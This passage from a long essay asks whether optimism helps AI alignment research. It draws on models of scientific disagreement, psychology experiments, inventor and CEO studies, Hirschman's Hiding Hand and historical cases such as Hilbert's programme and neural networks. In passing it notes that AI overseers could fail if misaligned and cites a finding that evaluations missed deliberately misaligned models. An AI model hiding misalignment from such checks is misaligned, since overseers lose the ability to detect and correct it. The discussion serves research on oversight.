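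In larger groups, the delay also became much longer. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, those who shared everything chose the better drug in 99.12% of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. Those who heard from only two neighbours chose it every time, but took 1,977 rounds. AI safety researchers working to a deadline could not wait that long.

This finding weakens the case for secrecy much more than the case for stubbornness. Rosenstock and colleagues found that a period of disagreement helped in all the models they discussed. For hard problems, they thought it was better for everyone to share their data while some people kept testing the less popular option. Researchers could also agree in advance how much evidence they need before dropping an idea, so that work on it would continue without anyone having to be stubborn.

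Alignment looks like one of the hard cases, since the field is small and its tests distinguish poorly between good and bad methods. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities these simple models describe. The models show how a field could give up on a good idea too early, but not how often this happens in AI safety.

### Whether AI safety meets the conditions

The ten researchers gain from splitting up because A and B are independent, so B can succeed when A fails. Suppose instead that both rely on the same assumption, which has a 0.6 chance of being true. If it is true, A's limit is 1 and B's is 0.5. If it is false, both fail. Each approach has the same chance of success as before, but putting seven people on A and three on B now gives the field a 0.597 chance, slightly less than the 0.599 from putting everyone on A. Splitting up doesn't help here because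 B can succeed only if the assumption is true, in which case A would probably have succeeded anyway.

Many approaches to alignment share assumptions. Researchers could supervise a strong system with a group of weaker ones or ask a trusted AI to check its work, but both methods could fail if the AI overseers were misaligned. Scientist AI is more independent, because Bengio wants to avoid giving the system goals. He has also called for several approaches. But if a company builds an uncontrollable system next year, any approach that is still unfinished will come too late.

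Delegating research to AI agents could make the field less varied than it looks. A thousand copies of one model may have the same blind spots, and even different models may have learned similar habits from similar data. If a company assigned half of its agents to one approach and half to another, both halves might still overlook the same flaw.

Policy work depends less on any particular design. A treaty that stopped companies from building dangerous systems could work even if nobody found a safe one. This is a good reason to want both optimists and pessimists about safe AI. People who expect to find a design tend to look for one, while people who don't are more likely to look for a proof that it can't exist or try to stop dangerous development, as MIRI did. The two kinds of work can conflict, though. Politicians who hear confident promises of a safe design may see less reason to restrict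 the companies.

For disagreement to help, researchers must also report their results honestly. In Zollman's model, doctors tell their contacts about failures as well as successes. Suppose a safety method works in 30% of attempts, and researchers publish every success but only one failure in three. Then 56% of the published attempts will be successes. Outsiders will overrate the method, and its supporters will find it easy to defend.

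AI companies have commercial reasons to keep some failures private, and academics usually gain more from reporting a success. Some researchers still publish discouraging results, such as the finding that standard evaluations failed to detect deliberately misaligned models. But nobody outside the companies knows how many failures remain unpublished, so it is hard to tell how openly the field reports its failures.

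Some participants may also be trying to persuade rather than learn. Rosenstock and colleagues mention a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which biased researchers try to win the others over, and communities do better when they are well connected. An AI company with a product to sell may behave like these biased researchers, which is another reason to let outsiders see its data.

The models fit AI safety worst when someone has to decide whether to build a system. In Kitcher's model, the field needs only one group to be right, and groups that are wrong do no harm. Kitcher also assumed that everyone can tell whether an answer is correct. With AI, one developer that wrongly believes its design is safe could endanger everyone. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of making that mistake and acting on it, the chance that at least one will is about 40%.

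A field whose researchers strongly believe in different designs will explore more of them, but it will also contain more people who sincerely vouch for a flawed one, which can make the research more dangerous to use. Researchers could ease this tradeoff by tolerating wide disagreement about what to study but requiring wide agreement before anyone builds a dangerous system. They would need a way to stop a confident developer whom the doubters had failed to convince.

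### Where the four positions part

Nearly all the people who hold the four positions would want researchers to work hard, report failures and abandon a design that can't work. They disagree mainly about three questions of fact.

1. **Does belief raise the chance of success?** If confidence makes people think better or persist longer, and nothing else does so as well, researchers have some reason to encourage it. If contracts, prizes or a sense of duty work equally well, they can have the effort without the false belief.
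2. **What do past research programmes show?** A few researchers persisted with neural networks when most of their colleagues had lost interest, and they turned out to be right. Other confident groups spent decades on ideas that failed. Anyone who wants to learn from these cases has to ask whether confidence caused the successes, and whether people remember the failures as well.
3. **Can people correct mistaken confidence in time?** A chemist who backs the wrong theory can change her mind after the next experiment. A developer who is wrong about a superhuman system may not get another experiment. The more warning that developers get from small failures, and the more willing they are to stop when they see one, the more optimism a field can afford.

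## Does optimism improve performance? Evidence from experiments, inventors and large projects

In *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) told people about Jane, who had just invested in a new business and had a 65% chance of success, and asked what she should think her chance was. People wanted her to have an accurate figure if she had important decisions to make, such as how to plan her other finances, but to believe a higher one if she needed motivation to work hard. This advice is sensible if optimism improves people's work, so the psychologists then tested whether it does.

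### Optimism on short tests

Volunteers took a practice test. The researchers then told a random half of them to expect a good score on the real test, and the other half to expect a poor one. In most versions, these scores were 70% and 30%. The researchers had invented the forecasts, but the volunteers believed them to some extent. In the first mathematics test, the encouraged group expected to get 68% right and the discouraged group 46%. Other volunteers, most of whom could win money for accurate predictions, predicted how the two groups would do.

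| Test | Encouraged group's score | Discouraged group's score | Actual gap in points | Predicted gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages from photographs | 42.7% | 39.4% | 3.3 | 14.2 |
| Mathematics, online | 45.3% | 44.0% | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| Mathematics, in person | 54.4% | 54.0% | 0.4 | 28.9 |
| Mathematics, online again | 38.4% | 45.0% | −6.6 | 14.6 |
| Finding Waldo in crowded pictures | 46.4% | 44.1% | 2.3 | 17.2 |

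Optimism improved performance far less than people predicted. In the second online mathematics test, the discouraged group even did better, probably because its members happened to be slightly better at mathematics. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for practice test scores.

The experiments can't rule out a small benefit from optimism. About 200 people took the first mathematics test, and their scores are compatible with anything from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of about seven. But the scores are very hard to reconcile with the twelve-point gain that the predictors expected.

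The Waldo test also measured persistence. People looked for the same small cartoon character hidden in a crowd in each of twelve pictures, and they could give up on a picture whenever they liked. The encouraged group searched for 15.0 minutes on average and the discouraged group for 12.4, so optimism made people search about 21% longer. But the encouraged group found only 5% more Waldos, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

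Even if that difference was real, the extra time was not very productive. The discouraged group found about 0.43 Waldos a minute, while the encouraged group's additional 2.6 minutes added only about 0.11 a minute. This is to be expected if people find the easy Waldos first. The earlier model of a researcher choosing her effort assumed that each unit of effort adds equally to her chance of success. If research is more like looking for Waldo, that model overstates how much confidence helps by making her work harder.

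These tests took minutes, so they may miss benefits that build up over years. They also compared optimism with something close to realism. In the first mathematics test, the discouraged group expected to get 46% right and got 44%, whereas the encouraged group expected 68% and got 45%. This is evidence against the value of overconfidence, but we can't infer much about despair from it, since someone who expected to get nothing right might not have attempted the test.

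Tenney and colleagues suggest that so many people believe in optimism, despite its small effect, because they often see confident athletes and students succeed and don't notice that many of them are confident because they are good. A meta-analysis by the psychologists Traci Sitzmann and Gillian Yeo (2013) supports this explanation. Across repeated tasks, people's past performance predicted their confidence better than their confidence predicted their later performance.

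### Imagining what could go wrong

Some people seem to do well because they expect trouble. In 1986 the psychologists Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor described "defensive pessimists", who have usually done well in the past but go into each new task expecting to do badly. They feel anxious, so they think through what might go wrong and prepare for it. In Norem and Cantor's experiments, the pessimists did about as well as optimists when left alone. But they did worse when the experimenters told them that, given their records, they should expect to do well. The same encouragement didn't hurt the optimists' performance.

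In a later experiment on mental arithmetic, Norem and Illingworth (1993) found that defensive pessimists did better if they first wrote down their thoughts about the task, while optimists did better if distracted from it. The benefit to the pessimists therefore seems to come from preparing for failure rather than from low expectations alone. The main weakness of this research is that the psychologists chose people who already used a strategy instead of assigning one, so the results don't show that an optimist would gain by becoming a defensive pessimist. But they do suggest that reassuring every worried researcher in a laboratory could make some of them worse at their jobs.

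Gabriele Oettingen, another psychologist, distinguishes expecting success from daydreaming about it. She and Doris Mayer (2002) followed job-seeking German graduates. Those who expected to find a job did better than those who didn't. But two years later, those who often had pleasant fantasies about getting one had sent fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less. Oettingen and Mayer did not randomly assign graduates to daydream, so something else about the daydreamers may explain their results.

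Oettingen's alternative is mental contrasting, in which a person pictures the goal and then the main obstacle to it. In her experiments, people who did this committed more strongly to goals they had a good chance of reaching and let go of goals they had little chance of reaching. Mental contrasting therefore makes effort depend more closely on a person's existing estimate of success, without raising that estimate. This helps a researcher who is choosing between projects, but it might weaken the commitment of one who has decided to work on alignment despite a 1% chance of success.

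Wang, Wang and Gai (2021) combined 21 studies, with about 16,000 participants, that tested mental contrasting together with plans of the form "if this obstacle comes up, I will do that". The average person who used the combination did better than about 63% of those who didn't. Because the studies tested the two together, they can't show how much of the benefit came from mental contrasting. Most of them also concerned goals such as studying or exercising more, where people know what to do and the difficulty is doing it.

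### Inventors who carried on after advice to stop

Canadian inventors provide evidence from much longer projects, on which they spent their own money. For a small fee, the Inventor's Assistance Program gave inventions a grade based on 37 criteria, such as the need for the product and the cost of making it. Inventors who got the lowest grade had very good reason to stop. Daniel Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that only five of the 411 inventions with that grade reached the market, and none of the five succeeded.

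*Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) found that 29% of inventors advised to quit kept spending money on their inventions and 51% kept spending time. After the advice, optimists spent 166% more money than pessimists. Inventors also spent more if they had already spent a lot, although that money was gone whether or not they continued.

Overconfidence, or trusting one's own judgement too much, had no effect on whether they continued. Adomdza, in *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, likewise found no significant effect of overconfidence among Canadian inventors, but did find effects of optimism and of the illusion of control, the belief that one can influence chance outcomes. So the inventors may have accepted that the experts were usually right but expected their own case to turn out well. That expectation is a disposition in the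 sense used here, and it persisted despite unusually good evidence against it.

The numbers come from surveys, so they depend on what inventors remembered and chose to report. Some inventors may also have become more optimistic because they had carried on, to justify the money they had spent. The studies didn't lower optimism in a randomly chosen group of inventors, so they can't show what effect that would have had.

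In *The Return to Independent Invention* (2003), Thomas Åstebro studied 1,091 inventions that the programme had assessed. Only 75 reached the market. Of those, 60% lost money, but six returned more than 1,400%. Even so, someone who had invested in the whole set would have earned about 11% a year, more than a safe investment would have returned but less than the long-run return on risky shares.

A funder who supports many alignment researchers is in a similar position to that investor. A few large successes could outweigh all the failures, even if most of the researchers would have been better off doing something else. This is a reason to fund many projects that are unlikely to succeed, but not to continue with all of them. None of the rare large successes among inventions came from those with the lowest grade, so optimists who kept working on those had almost no chance of a large gain to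 offset their losses.

### Overconfident chief executives

Developing new technology requires taking risks, and an overconfident chief executive may take more of them. In *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, Galasso and Simcoe (2011) inferred overconfidence from how chief executives handled their stock options, which are rights to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. When the market price is far above that price, a cautious chief executive exercises the options and sells the shares, because her job and much of her wealth already depend on the company. Galasso and Simcoe classed chief executives as overconfident if they kept such options after they were free to exercise them.

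The study covered 627 chief executives of 290 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. According to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Overconfident CEOs boost innovation, study says*, companies with overconfident chief executives spent about 15% more on research and development and had 25–35% more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. If both figures are right, each dollar of research produced roughly 9–17% more by this measure, so extra spending doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

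Inside knowledge could also explain the association. A chief executive who knows that her laboratories are close to a breakthrough has good reason to keep her stock options, and she would be right rather than overconfident. Galasso and Simcoe found the same association when they compared a company with itself at different times. This rules out the explanation that some companies are always more inventive, but it doesn't rule out inside knowledge, because a company's prospects also change over time.

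Greater talent is a less likely explanation. *What is CEO Overconfidence?*, by Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, compared the options measure with detailed assessments of chief executives' personalities. Those who held their options tended to have less general ability, which is consistent with overrating themselves. But they also differed from other chief executives in several specific characteristics, so a trait other than confidence might have led them to innovate.

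Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012) found a similar pattern for 1993–2003. Overconfident chief executives got more patents and citations for a given amount of research spending, but only in industries that were already innovative. Their companies' share prices were also more volatile. The companies may not have benefited overall, because, as the blog post *Overconfidence leads to innovation* (2010) points out, such executives also tend to destroy value through unprofitable mergers.

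Overconfident leaders may do best when someone can check them. Kraft, Dickler and Withers (2023) found in *When Do Firms Benefit from Overconfident CEOs?* that overconfident chief executives produced the most breakthrough innovations when their boards had both expertise and power. In those companies, the increase in breakthroughs was 128% of the sample's average. Overconfident chief executives produced fewer breakthroughs under powerful boards that lacked expertise than under boards that had little of either.

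One plausible reason is that expert directors can distinguish a bold project from a hopeless one, while powerful directors who don't understand the technology block both. But companies don't choose their boards at random, and a company close to a breakthrough may attract expert directors more easily.

### Hirschman's Hiding Hand

The economist Albert Hirschman made the best-known argument that people benefit from underestimating difficulty. He studied eleven development projects for his book *Development Projects Observed* (1967) and noticed that planners often had no idea how hard a project would be. He thought this was lucky, because they would otherwise never have started. Once they were stuck with it, they had to solve its problems, and they turned out to be more inventive than they had expected. He called this the Hiding Hand, as if a helpful hand had hidden the difficulties from them.

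One of Hirschman's favourite examples was the Karnaphuli paper mill in what was then East Pakistan. The mill made paper from local bamboo. Soon after it opened, the bamboo flowered and died, as bamboo does once every few decades. The managers found other supplies and began research into faster-growing plants, and he thought the mill ended up with a more varied and secure supply than its planners had intended. If the planners had known about the flowering, they might not have built the mill.

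In Hirschman's argument, planners underestimate both a project's difficulties and their own ability to deal with them, and the two mistakes cancel out. Someone who judged both correctly would start the same worthwhile projects. So the Hiding Hand helps people who underrate themselves, and Hirschman thought it was most useful in poor countries, where planners lacked confidence in their creativity. An optimist who already overrates her ingenuity gets no such benefit from underrating the difficulties too.

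*The Iron Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle* (2019) acknowledges that Hirschman knew some projects end in disaster. But he wrote that people "typically" take on new tasks because they underestimate the challenge, and his examples suggested that ingenuity usually rescues them. His eleven projects are far too few to show that. In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), Flyvbjerg and Sunstein compare his method to studying successful entrepreneurs, finding that nearly all are optimists, and concluding that optimism causes success, even though most failed entrepreneurs may have been optimists too.

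### A test on 2,062 projects

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested the idea on a database of 2,062 large projects, including dams, railways and bridges, from 104 countries and dating from 1927 to 2013. They measured difficulty by how far construction costs exceeded the forecast, and ingenuity by how far benefits in the first year of operation exceeded the forecast. If Hirschman was right, projects that exceeded their cost forecasts should usually have exceeded their benefit forecasts by even more.

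Hirschman's pattern held in only about a fifth of projects, as Flyvbjerg reported in a later reply to critics, *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018). Flyvbjerg and Sunstein concluded that planners usually underestimate costs and overestimate benefits, so optimism harms them twice. They called this the Malevolent Hiding Hand.

The test compares projects with their forecasts, which is different from asking whether anyone should have built them. Three invented projects show the difference:

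| Project | Forecast cost | Forecast benefit | Actual cost | Actual benefit | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 110 | 150 | 170 | 20 |
| B | 100 | 200 | 150 | 180 | 30 |
| C | 100 | 110 | 150 | 100 | −50 |

Only project A shows the Hiding Hand. A planner who had foreseen its cost but not its extra benefit would have rejected it and missed a gain of 20. Projects B and C fail Hirschman's test, but B was still worth building, while in C optimism caused a loss. The 80% of projects that fail the test could include many like B, so 80% is not the share of projects in which optimism caused a loss.

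The test also cannot show how much of the error came from optimism. Planners compete for funding, and Flyvbjerg and Sunstein think some deliberately underestimate costs to get their projects approved. Others want approval and come to believe their own figures.

### Ika's reply

Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, accused Flyvbjerg of testing a straw man. Ika also found it ironic that Flyvbjerg had used cost–benefit analysis to refute Hirschman, who distrusted it. Construction costs and first-year benefits leave out the rest of a project's life, its unintended effects, and how people solved its problems. They could miss, for example, the later benefits of a railway that loses money in its first year but eventually transforms a region.

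Flyvbjerg replied that the measurements do reflect difficulties and solutions, because a difficulty raises costs or reduces benefits and a clever solution does the opposite. Projects that disappoint in their first year also tend to disappoint later. On wider effects, he cited Roger Vickerman's review of transport projects, which found that such effects typically add 10–20% to the benefits where they exist at all. That would be enough to reverse a narrow failure, but few others. In the example above, adding 20% to project C's benefit would still leave it with a loss of 30.

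Ika also collected his own data on 161 World Bank projects and found that the Hiding Hand was more common than the planning fallacy, the tendency to make plans that are unrealistically close to the best case. He asked each project's supervisor to rate aspects of the project's performance on a seven-point scale. He counted a project as a case of the Hiding Hand if its management had failed but the project had succeeded, and as a case of the planning fallacy if both had failed. According to Flyvbjerg, the planning fallacy appeared in only 3% of Ika's projects, and the Hiding Hand was four times as common.

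Flyvbjerg had two good objections. Supervisors may remember their projects as more successful than they were, or want others to think so. And Ika counted ratings from 1 to 3 as failure and from 4 to 7 as success, so even random answers would produce more successes than failures.

But the scale alone can't explain Ika's result. If supervisors had answered at random, the Hiding Hand would have appeared in 4/7 × 3/7, or about 24%, of projects and the planning fallacy in 3/7 × 3/7, or about 18%. That is a ratio of four to three, whereas Ika found four to one. A more likely explanation is that supervisors remembered their projects too favorably, which would hide many of the failures.

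Even if Ika's figures are right, they don't support Hirschman's claim that the Hiding Hand is typical. It appeared in only 12% of Ika's projects (four times 3%), less than the one in five that Flyvbjerg himself found. Most of Ika's projects showed neither pattern. He and Flyvbjerg therefore disagree much more about how often optimism leads to failure than about how often ingenuity rescues optimistic projects.

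Other critics objected to testing Hirschman's idea statistically at all. Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, blamed Flyvbjerg's method rather than the Hiding Hand. Room (2018), in *The Hiding Hand*, admitted that Hirschman had argued his case poorly but thought Flyvbjerg was too quick to dismiss it. They are right that a story can show how something works even if it rarely happens. But Ika, who defends Hirschman, calls the Karnaphuli mill "a disastrous development failure", and several other projects Hirschman counted as successes also failed soon after he finished his study.

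Later research has not settled the dispute. ENR's *Study* describes an analysis that found that projects with large average cost overruns also tend to have large average shortfalls in benefits, but it used the same 2,062 projects, so it isn't an independent replication. Ika, Pinto and Love (2022), in *Moving Beyond the Planning Fallacy*, tried to combine the two theories. *Exploring and Advancing the Fifth Hand Principle of Project Behavior* then applied the combined version to a project at the Danish tax authority, but one case can't show how often either pattern occurs. Nobody has yet established when ingenuity rescues a project, though both sides want to know.

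### When nobody knows whether there is a solution

Most of the people in these studies knew their problem had a solution, but alignment researchers don't know whether theirs does. Engineers had built bridges before, and every picture contained Waldo, so someone who kept looking might waste a few minutes but could still find him. The inventors are a closer comparison because many of their inventions had no market, and optimism mostly led them to lose more money.

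But the inventors could get advice from assessors whose forecasts had proved accurate. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting which approaches to alignment will work. A researcher whose colleagues tell her to stop therefore has less reason to listen than an inventor whose idea got the lowest grade. She also has no reliable way to learn that she should stop, so her optimism could keep her working on a failing approach for many more years.

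The advice people gave Jane is hard to follow in research too. Jane could work out her chances, decide whether to invest, and only then allow herself some optimism. A researcher has to decide after every experiment whether to continue, and the optimism that keeps her working may also affect how she reads the result. It could help if the researcher stayed hopeful while someone else, who understands the work and doesn't depend on its success, decided whether to keep funding it. The findings about expert boards give this idea some support, though running a company is very different from alignment research.

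Hirschman's mechanism probably works less well in research than in construction. Half a bridge is useless, so its builders have a strong reason to find a way to finish it. A researcher can usually drop an idea when it becomes difficult, so underestimating the difficulty may only lead her to start a project and then give up. But an abandoned research project can leave results that others use, which makes it less wasteful than half a bridge. A group that has hired staff and committed to building data centres is more like the bridge builders, because it can't change direction as cheaply.

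Persistence in alignment research can lead someone to accept a method that doesn't work, a risk that is absent from a Waldo puzzle because everyone knows what Waldo looks like. Suppose a researcher tries a series of ineffective safety methods, each with a 5% chance of passing her test by luck. If she gives up after ten, there is a 40% chance that at least one has passed. If optimism keeps her going until she has tried thirty, the chance rises to 79%, and she is likely to believe that a method that passed works. With a second, independent test that has the same error rate, the chance that at least one of the thirty passes both tests is about 7%. The more persistent a researcher is, the more she needs somebody else to check her successes.

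## Ambitious research programmes and what their confidence contributed

Defenders of confident research often argue from history. They can point to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the few others who persisted with neural networks, which developers later used to build today's AI. Such stories cover decades of real research, which no laboratory experiment can do, but the famous ones are a badly biased sample.

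### Why famous cases mislead

Suppose 1,000 researchers spend their careers on ideas most of their colleagues reject, and 20 of them turn out to be right. Historians write about all 20, and about five of the 980 who were wrong. Someone who reads these histories will find that stubborn researchers were right in 20 cases out of 25, or 80%, when the true figure is 2%. Even knowing the true figure, the reader would need to know how often equally able people succeeded with similar ideas when they were less sure of them to tell whether stubbornness helped.

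Failures are hard to count because researchers seldom publish them. Ostrovsky and Skeith wrote in *Algebraic Lower Bounds for Computing on Encrypted Data* (2007) that for every useful cryptographic protocol in print there were many dead ends "lying at the bottom of stacks of paper upon researchers' desks". This was their impression, and nobody has checked it.

Knowing how a story ended also makes the ending look more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each possible outcome had been. People he had told the outcome rated it more likely than those he hadn't. Similarly, a researcher who turned out to be right can seem to have had good reasons.

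A fair judgement therefore starts from what people believed and knew at the time, since whether a belief turned out to be true doesn't show whether it was well founded. The four cases below come from mathematics, AI, nuclear physics and cryptography. Because they are also famous, they can't show how often confidence leads to success, but they do show some of its effects on the research.

### Hilbert's programme

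In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the theory of sets, which mathematicians were beginning to use as the basis of their subject. The set of all sets that don't contain themselves contains itself if, and only if, it doesn't. In the 1920s David Hilbert, a leading mathematician, developed a plan to protect mathematics from such contradictions. Mathematicians would write all of it as a formal system, a list of axioms with rules so exact that checking a proof would need no judgement. Then they would prove, using only simple reasoning about finite strings of symbols, that the system could never produce a contradiction. Hilbert also hoped that the system would settle every mathematical question, and that someone would find a mechanical procedure for telling which statements it could prove.

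Hilbert had said in 1900 that every definite mathematical problem must have a solution, and that this conviction was "a powerful incentive to the worker". He was arguing against the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond, who had claimed that some things would remain unknown forever. But Hilbert counted a proof of impossibility as a solution. For example, his doctoral supervisor, Ferdinand von Lindemann, had proved that it is impossible to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using a ruler and compass. Believing that every problem has a solution in this sense gives a researcher as much reason to look for an impossibility proof as for a construction. The programme of the 1920s needed the more specific belief that simple methods were enough to prove consistency.

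He had some grounds for this. In 1899 he had shown that geometry was free of contradiction if arithmetic was, and his younger colleagues later proved that some limited systems were consistent. But in 1928 he overstated their results, telling a congress in Bologna that Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had proved arithmetic consistent, when their proofs covered only a weaker system.

On 8 September 1930, Hilbert ended a speech in Königsberg with the words "We must know. We will know." The day before, during a general discussion at a smaller conference in the same city, the 24-year-old logician Kurt Gödel had mentioned a result that made it impossible to carry out Hilbert's programme as planned. Von Neumann was one of the few people who saw what it meant.

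Gödel's result applies to any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a machine could check. He gave every formula and every proof a number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. This let him write a sentence of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "this system contains no proof of G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. So a consistent system can't prove G, which means G is true. The system can't disprove G either, as long as it proves no false statements about numbers.

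A second theorem did more damage to Hilbert's plan. The system can carry out most of this argument, so it can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove that it was consistent, it could combine the two to prove G, which is impossible. So no such system can prove its own consistency. Hilbert wanted to use methods even simpler than ordinary arithmetic, and those can't prove the system's consistency if the system itself can't. Gödel at first left open the possibility that some simple method lay outside the system, but most logicians came to think that none did.

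The theorems don't rule out every proof of consistency. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that arithmetic is consistent by adding one principle that arithmetic can't prove, and some mathematicians consider this a partial success for Hilbert. Gödel also didn't find a question that must stay unanswered forever. Mathematicians can add G to the axioms, although the larger system will then have an unprovable sentence of its own.

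The programme produced a great deal even though it failed. Proof theory, the mathematical study of proofs, grew out of it. So did much of the theory of computation, because Hilbert's hope for a mechanical procedure led people to ask whether one could exist. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved that none could. For his proof, Turing had to define a mechanical procedure precisely, and the imaginary machine he described became the standard model of a computer. Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can control a superintelligent system relies on a theorem from this work.

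Hilbert's confidence deserves some of the credit because it attracted exceptional people to the problem. One was Gödel, who by his own account discovered incompleteness while trying to carry out part of the programme. But the American logician Emil Post, starting from Russell's logic, had come close to the same result in unpublished work in the early 1920s, so someone would probably have found it without Hilbert. Hilbert's precision was a clearer contribution. He stated his goals exactly enough for others to prove them impossible, which nobody can do with a vague goal. No one has stated the goal of alignment as exactly.

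Von Neumann, who had believed in Hilbert's programme, gave it up within months of Gödel's proof. Hilbert still wrote in 1934 that it was a mistake to think Gödel had shown the programme couldn't work. His stubbornness did little harm, because younger logicians could read the proof for themselves and nobody's life depended on whether arithmetic was consistent.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

Artificial intelligence began with forecasts as confident as Hilbert's. Herbert Simon gave a lecture in November 1957 predicting what computers would do within ten years, and he and Allen Newell published it in 1958. They had better grounds than most forecasters, because they and the programmer Cliff Shaw had written a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of a book on logic by Russell and Alfred North Whitehead.

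| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved a conjecture about algebra from the 1930s, which people had supplied |
| A computer will write music that critics value | Critics were still arguing about such music in the 1990s |
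| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs | Such theories became common, but never the majority |

Simon and Newell were right that a computer could beat the world chess champion, but it took four times as long as they had said. When their ten years were up, the best program played like an ordinary club player. In 1968 the Scottish champion, David Levy, bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match in the next ten years, and he won. Levy disputed only the chess equivalent of "in time", one of the four claims about safe AI.

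The effect of their optimism on research is harder to judge. Confident forecasts probably helped persuade the American military's research agency to spend millions of dollars on AI in the 1960s while asking for few specific results. But they also gave critics something to attack. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used them in 1965 to compare AI with alchemy. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's science funders that the field had not delivered what it had promised, and Britain cut its support sharply. If Simon had said forty years instead of ten, Lighthill would have had less to criticise, but fewer people might have funded the research.

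### The researchers who kept to neural networks

Newell and Simon wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to rules. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, built the perceptron, a machine that learned from examples. His supporters were at least as optimistic as Newell and Simon. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron's successors to walk, talk, reproduce themselves and be conscious.

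A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold. Rosenblatt proved that his training method would find suitable weights whenever they existed, but for some tasks they don't. Suppose the perceptron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 only if exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*.

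- With both inputs at 0, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so *t* is at least 0.
- With one input at 1, the output must be 1, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*.
- With both inputs at 1, the output must be 0, so *a* + *b* is at most *t*.

If *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*, then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*. That contradicts the last condition, so no weights will work, however long the perceptron trains.

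Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general results of this kind in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). For example, they showed that a perceptron whose parts each look at only a few points of a picture can't always tell whether a shape is in one piece. In the popular story, these results proved that neural networks were a dead end, and researchers abandoned them until the 1980s.

Minsky and Papert had proved less than that, because their theorems covered only networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Adding a layer solves the two-input problem. One unit can detect "at least one input is 1", another can detect "both are 1", and the output unit can turn on when the first is active and the second is not. Minsky and Papert knew this. They offered only their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" about larger networks, and they called finding out whether they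 were right an important research problem. In practice, nobody knew a good way to train several layers. Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, calls this a "reverse salient", a lagging part that holds back the rest of a technology.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, asked how a limited proof came to count as the end of neural networks. Researchers at the time interpreted the results in different ways. Olazaran argues that the harsh interpretation became the official one because symbolic AI was establishing itself as a discipline, with its own funding and authorities, and this interpretation helped justify that. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the official history. Papert (1988) complained that the standard version had cast him in a "romantic story" that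 resembled a fairy tale.

Neural networks might have made little progress in the 1970s even if Minsky and Papert had praised them. A reader pointed out in a comment on the essay *The Perceptron Controversy* that such networks need a huge number of connections, and that special hardware for them would have been unaffordable. So it's easy to overestimate how much damage the pessimists did.

Hinton started his doctorate in Edinburgh in 1972, and his supervisor kept urging him to work on something else. He had strong reason to think a solution existed, because the brain is a network of simple units that learns. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers. The method works backwards from the output to find how much each weight contributed to an error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Interest in neural networks revived,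 then fell again in the 1990s when other methods did as well with less trouble, but Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun carried on. From 2004 CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, funded a small group led by Hinton.

In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered a contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. The right category was missing from their network's five best guesses for 15% of the photographs, compared with 26% for the next best team. Most of the field switched to neural networks over the next few years.

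Hinton's group kept neural network research going, much as Zollman's stubborn doctors keep testing a new drug, so skilled people were ready. But the success also depended on 1.2 million labelled photographs and on fast graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games. If everyone had given up in 2000, somebody would probably have tried neural networks again once such chips were cheap. So the group's persistence probably brought the breakthrough forward by some years, but it may not have been necessary.

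Douglas Lenat was at least as persistent. He believed that a computer would need millions of facts about everyday life before it could reason sensibly, and in 1984 he began a project called Cyc to write them down by hand. He was still working on it shortly before he died in 2023. Cyc had some commercial uses but did not lead to the general intelligence he had hoped for. An outsider in 1990 could hardly have told from the two men's determination which of them was right.

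Alignment researchers lack Hinton's best argument, because nobody has seen a superhuman system that stays safe. It is also unclear whether the world is better off for his success. He and Bengio now spend much of their time warning about the systems their research made possible.

### Szilard, Fermi and two kinds of caution

Physicists faced a danger of their own in early 1939. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found in Berlin that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split atom released more neutrons, those might split more atoms in a chain reaction that could release enormous energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had imagined such a reaction years before, and he wanted his colleagues to keep their results from Nazi Germany.

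Szilard recalled that he and the physicist Isidor Rabi raised the possibility of a chain reaction with Enrico Fermi, who thought it was remote. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard later wrote that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

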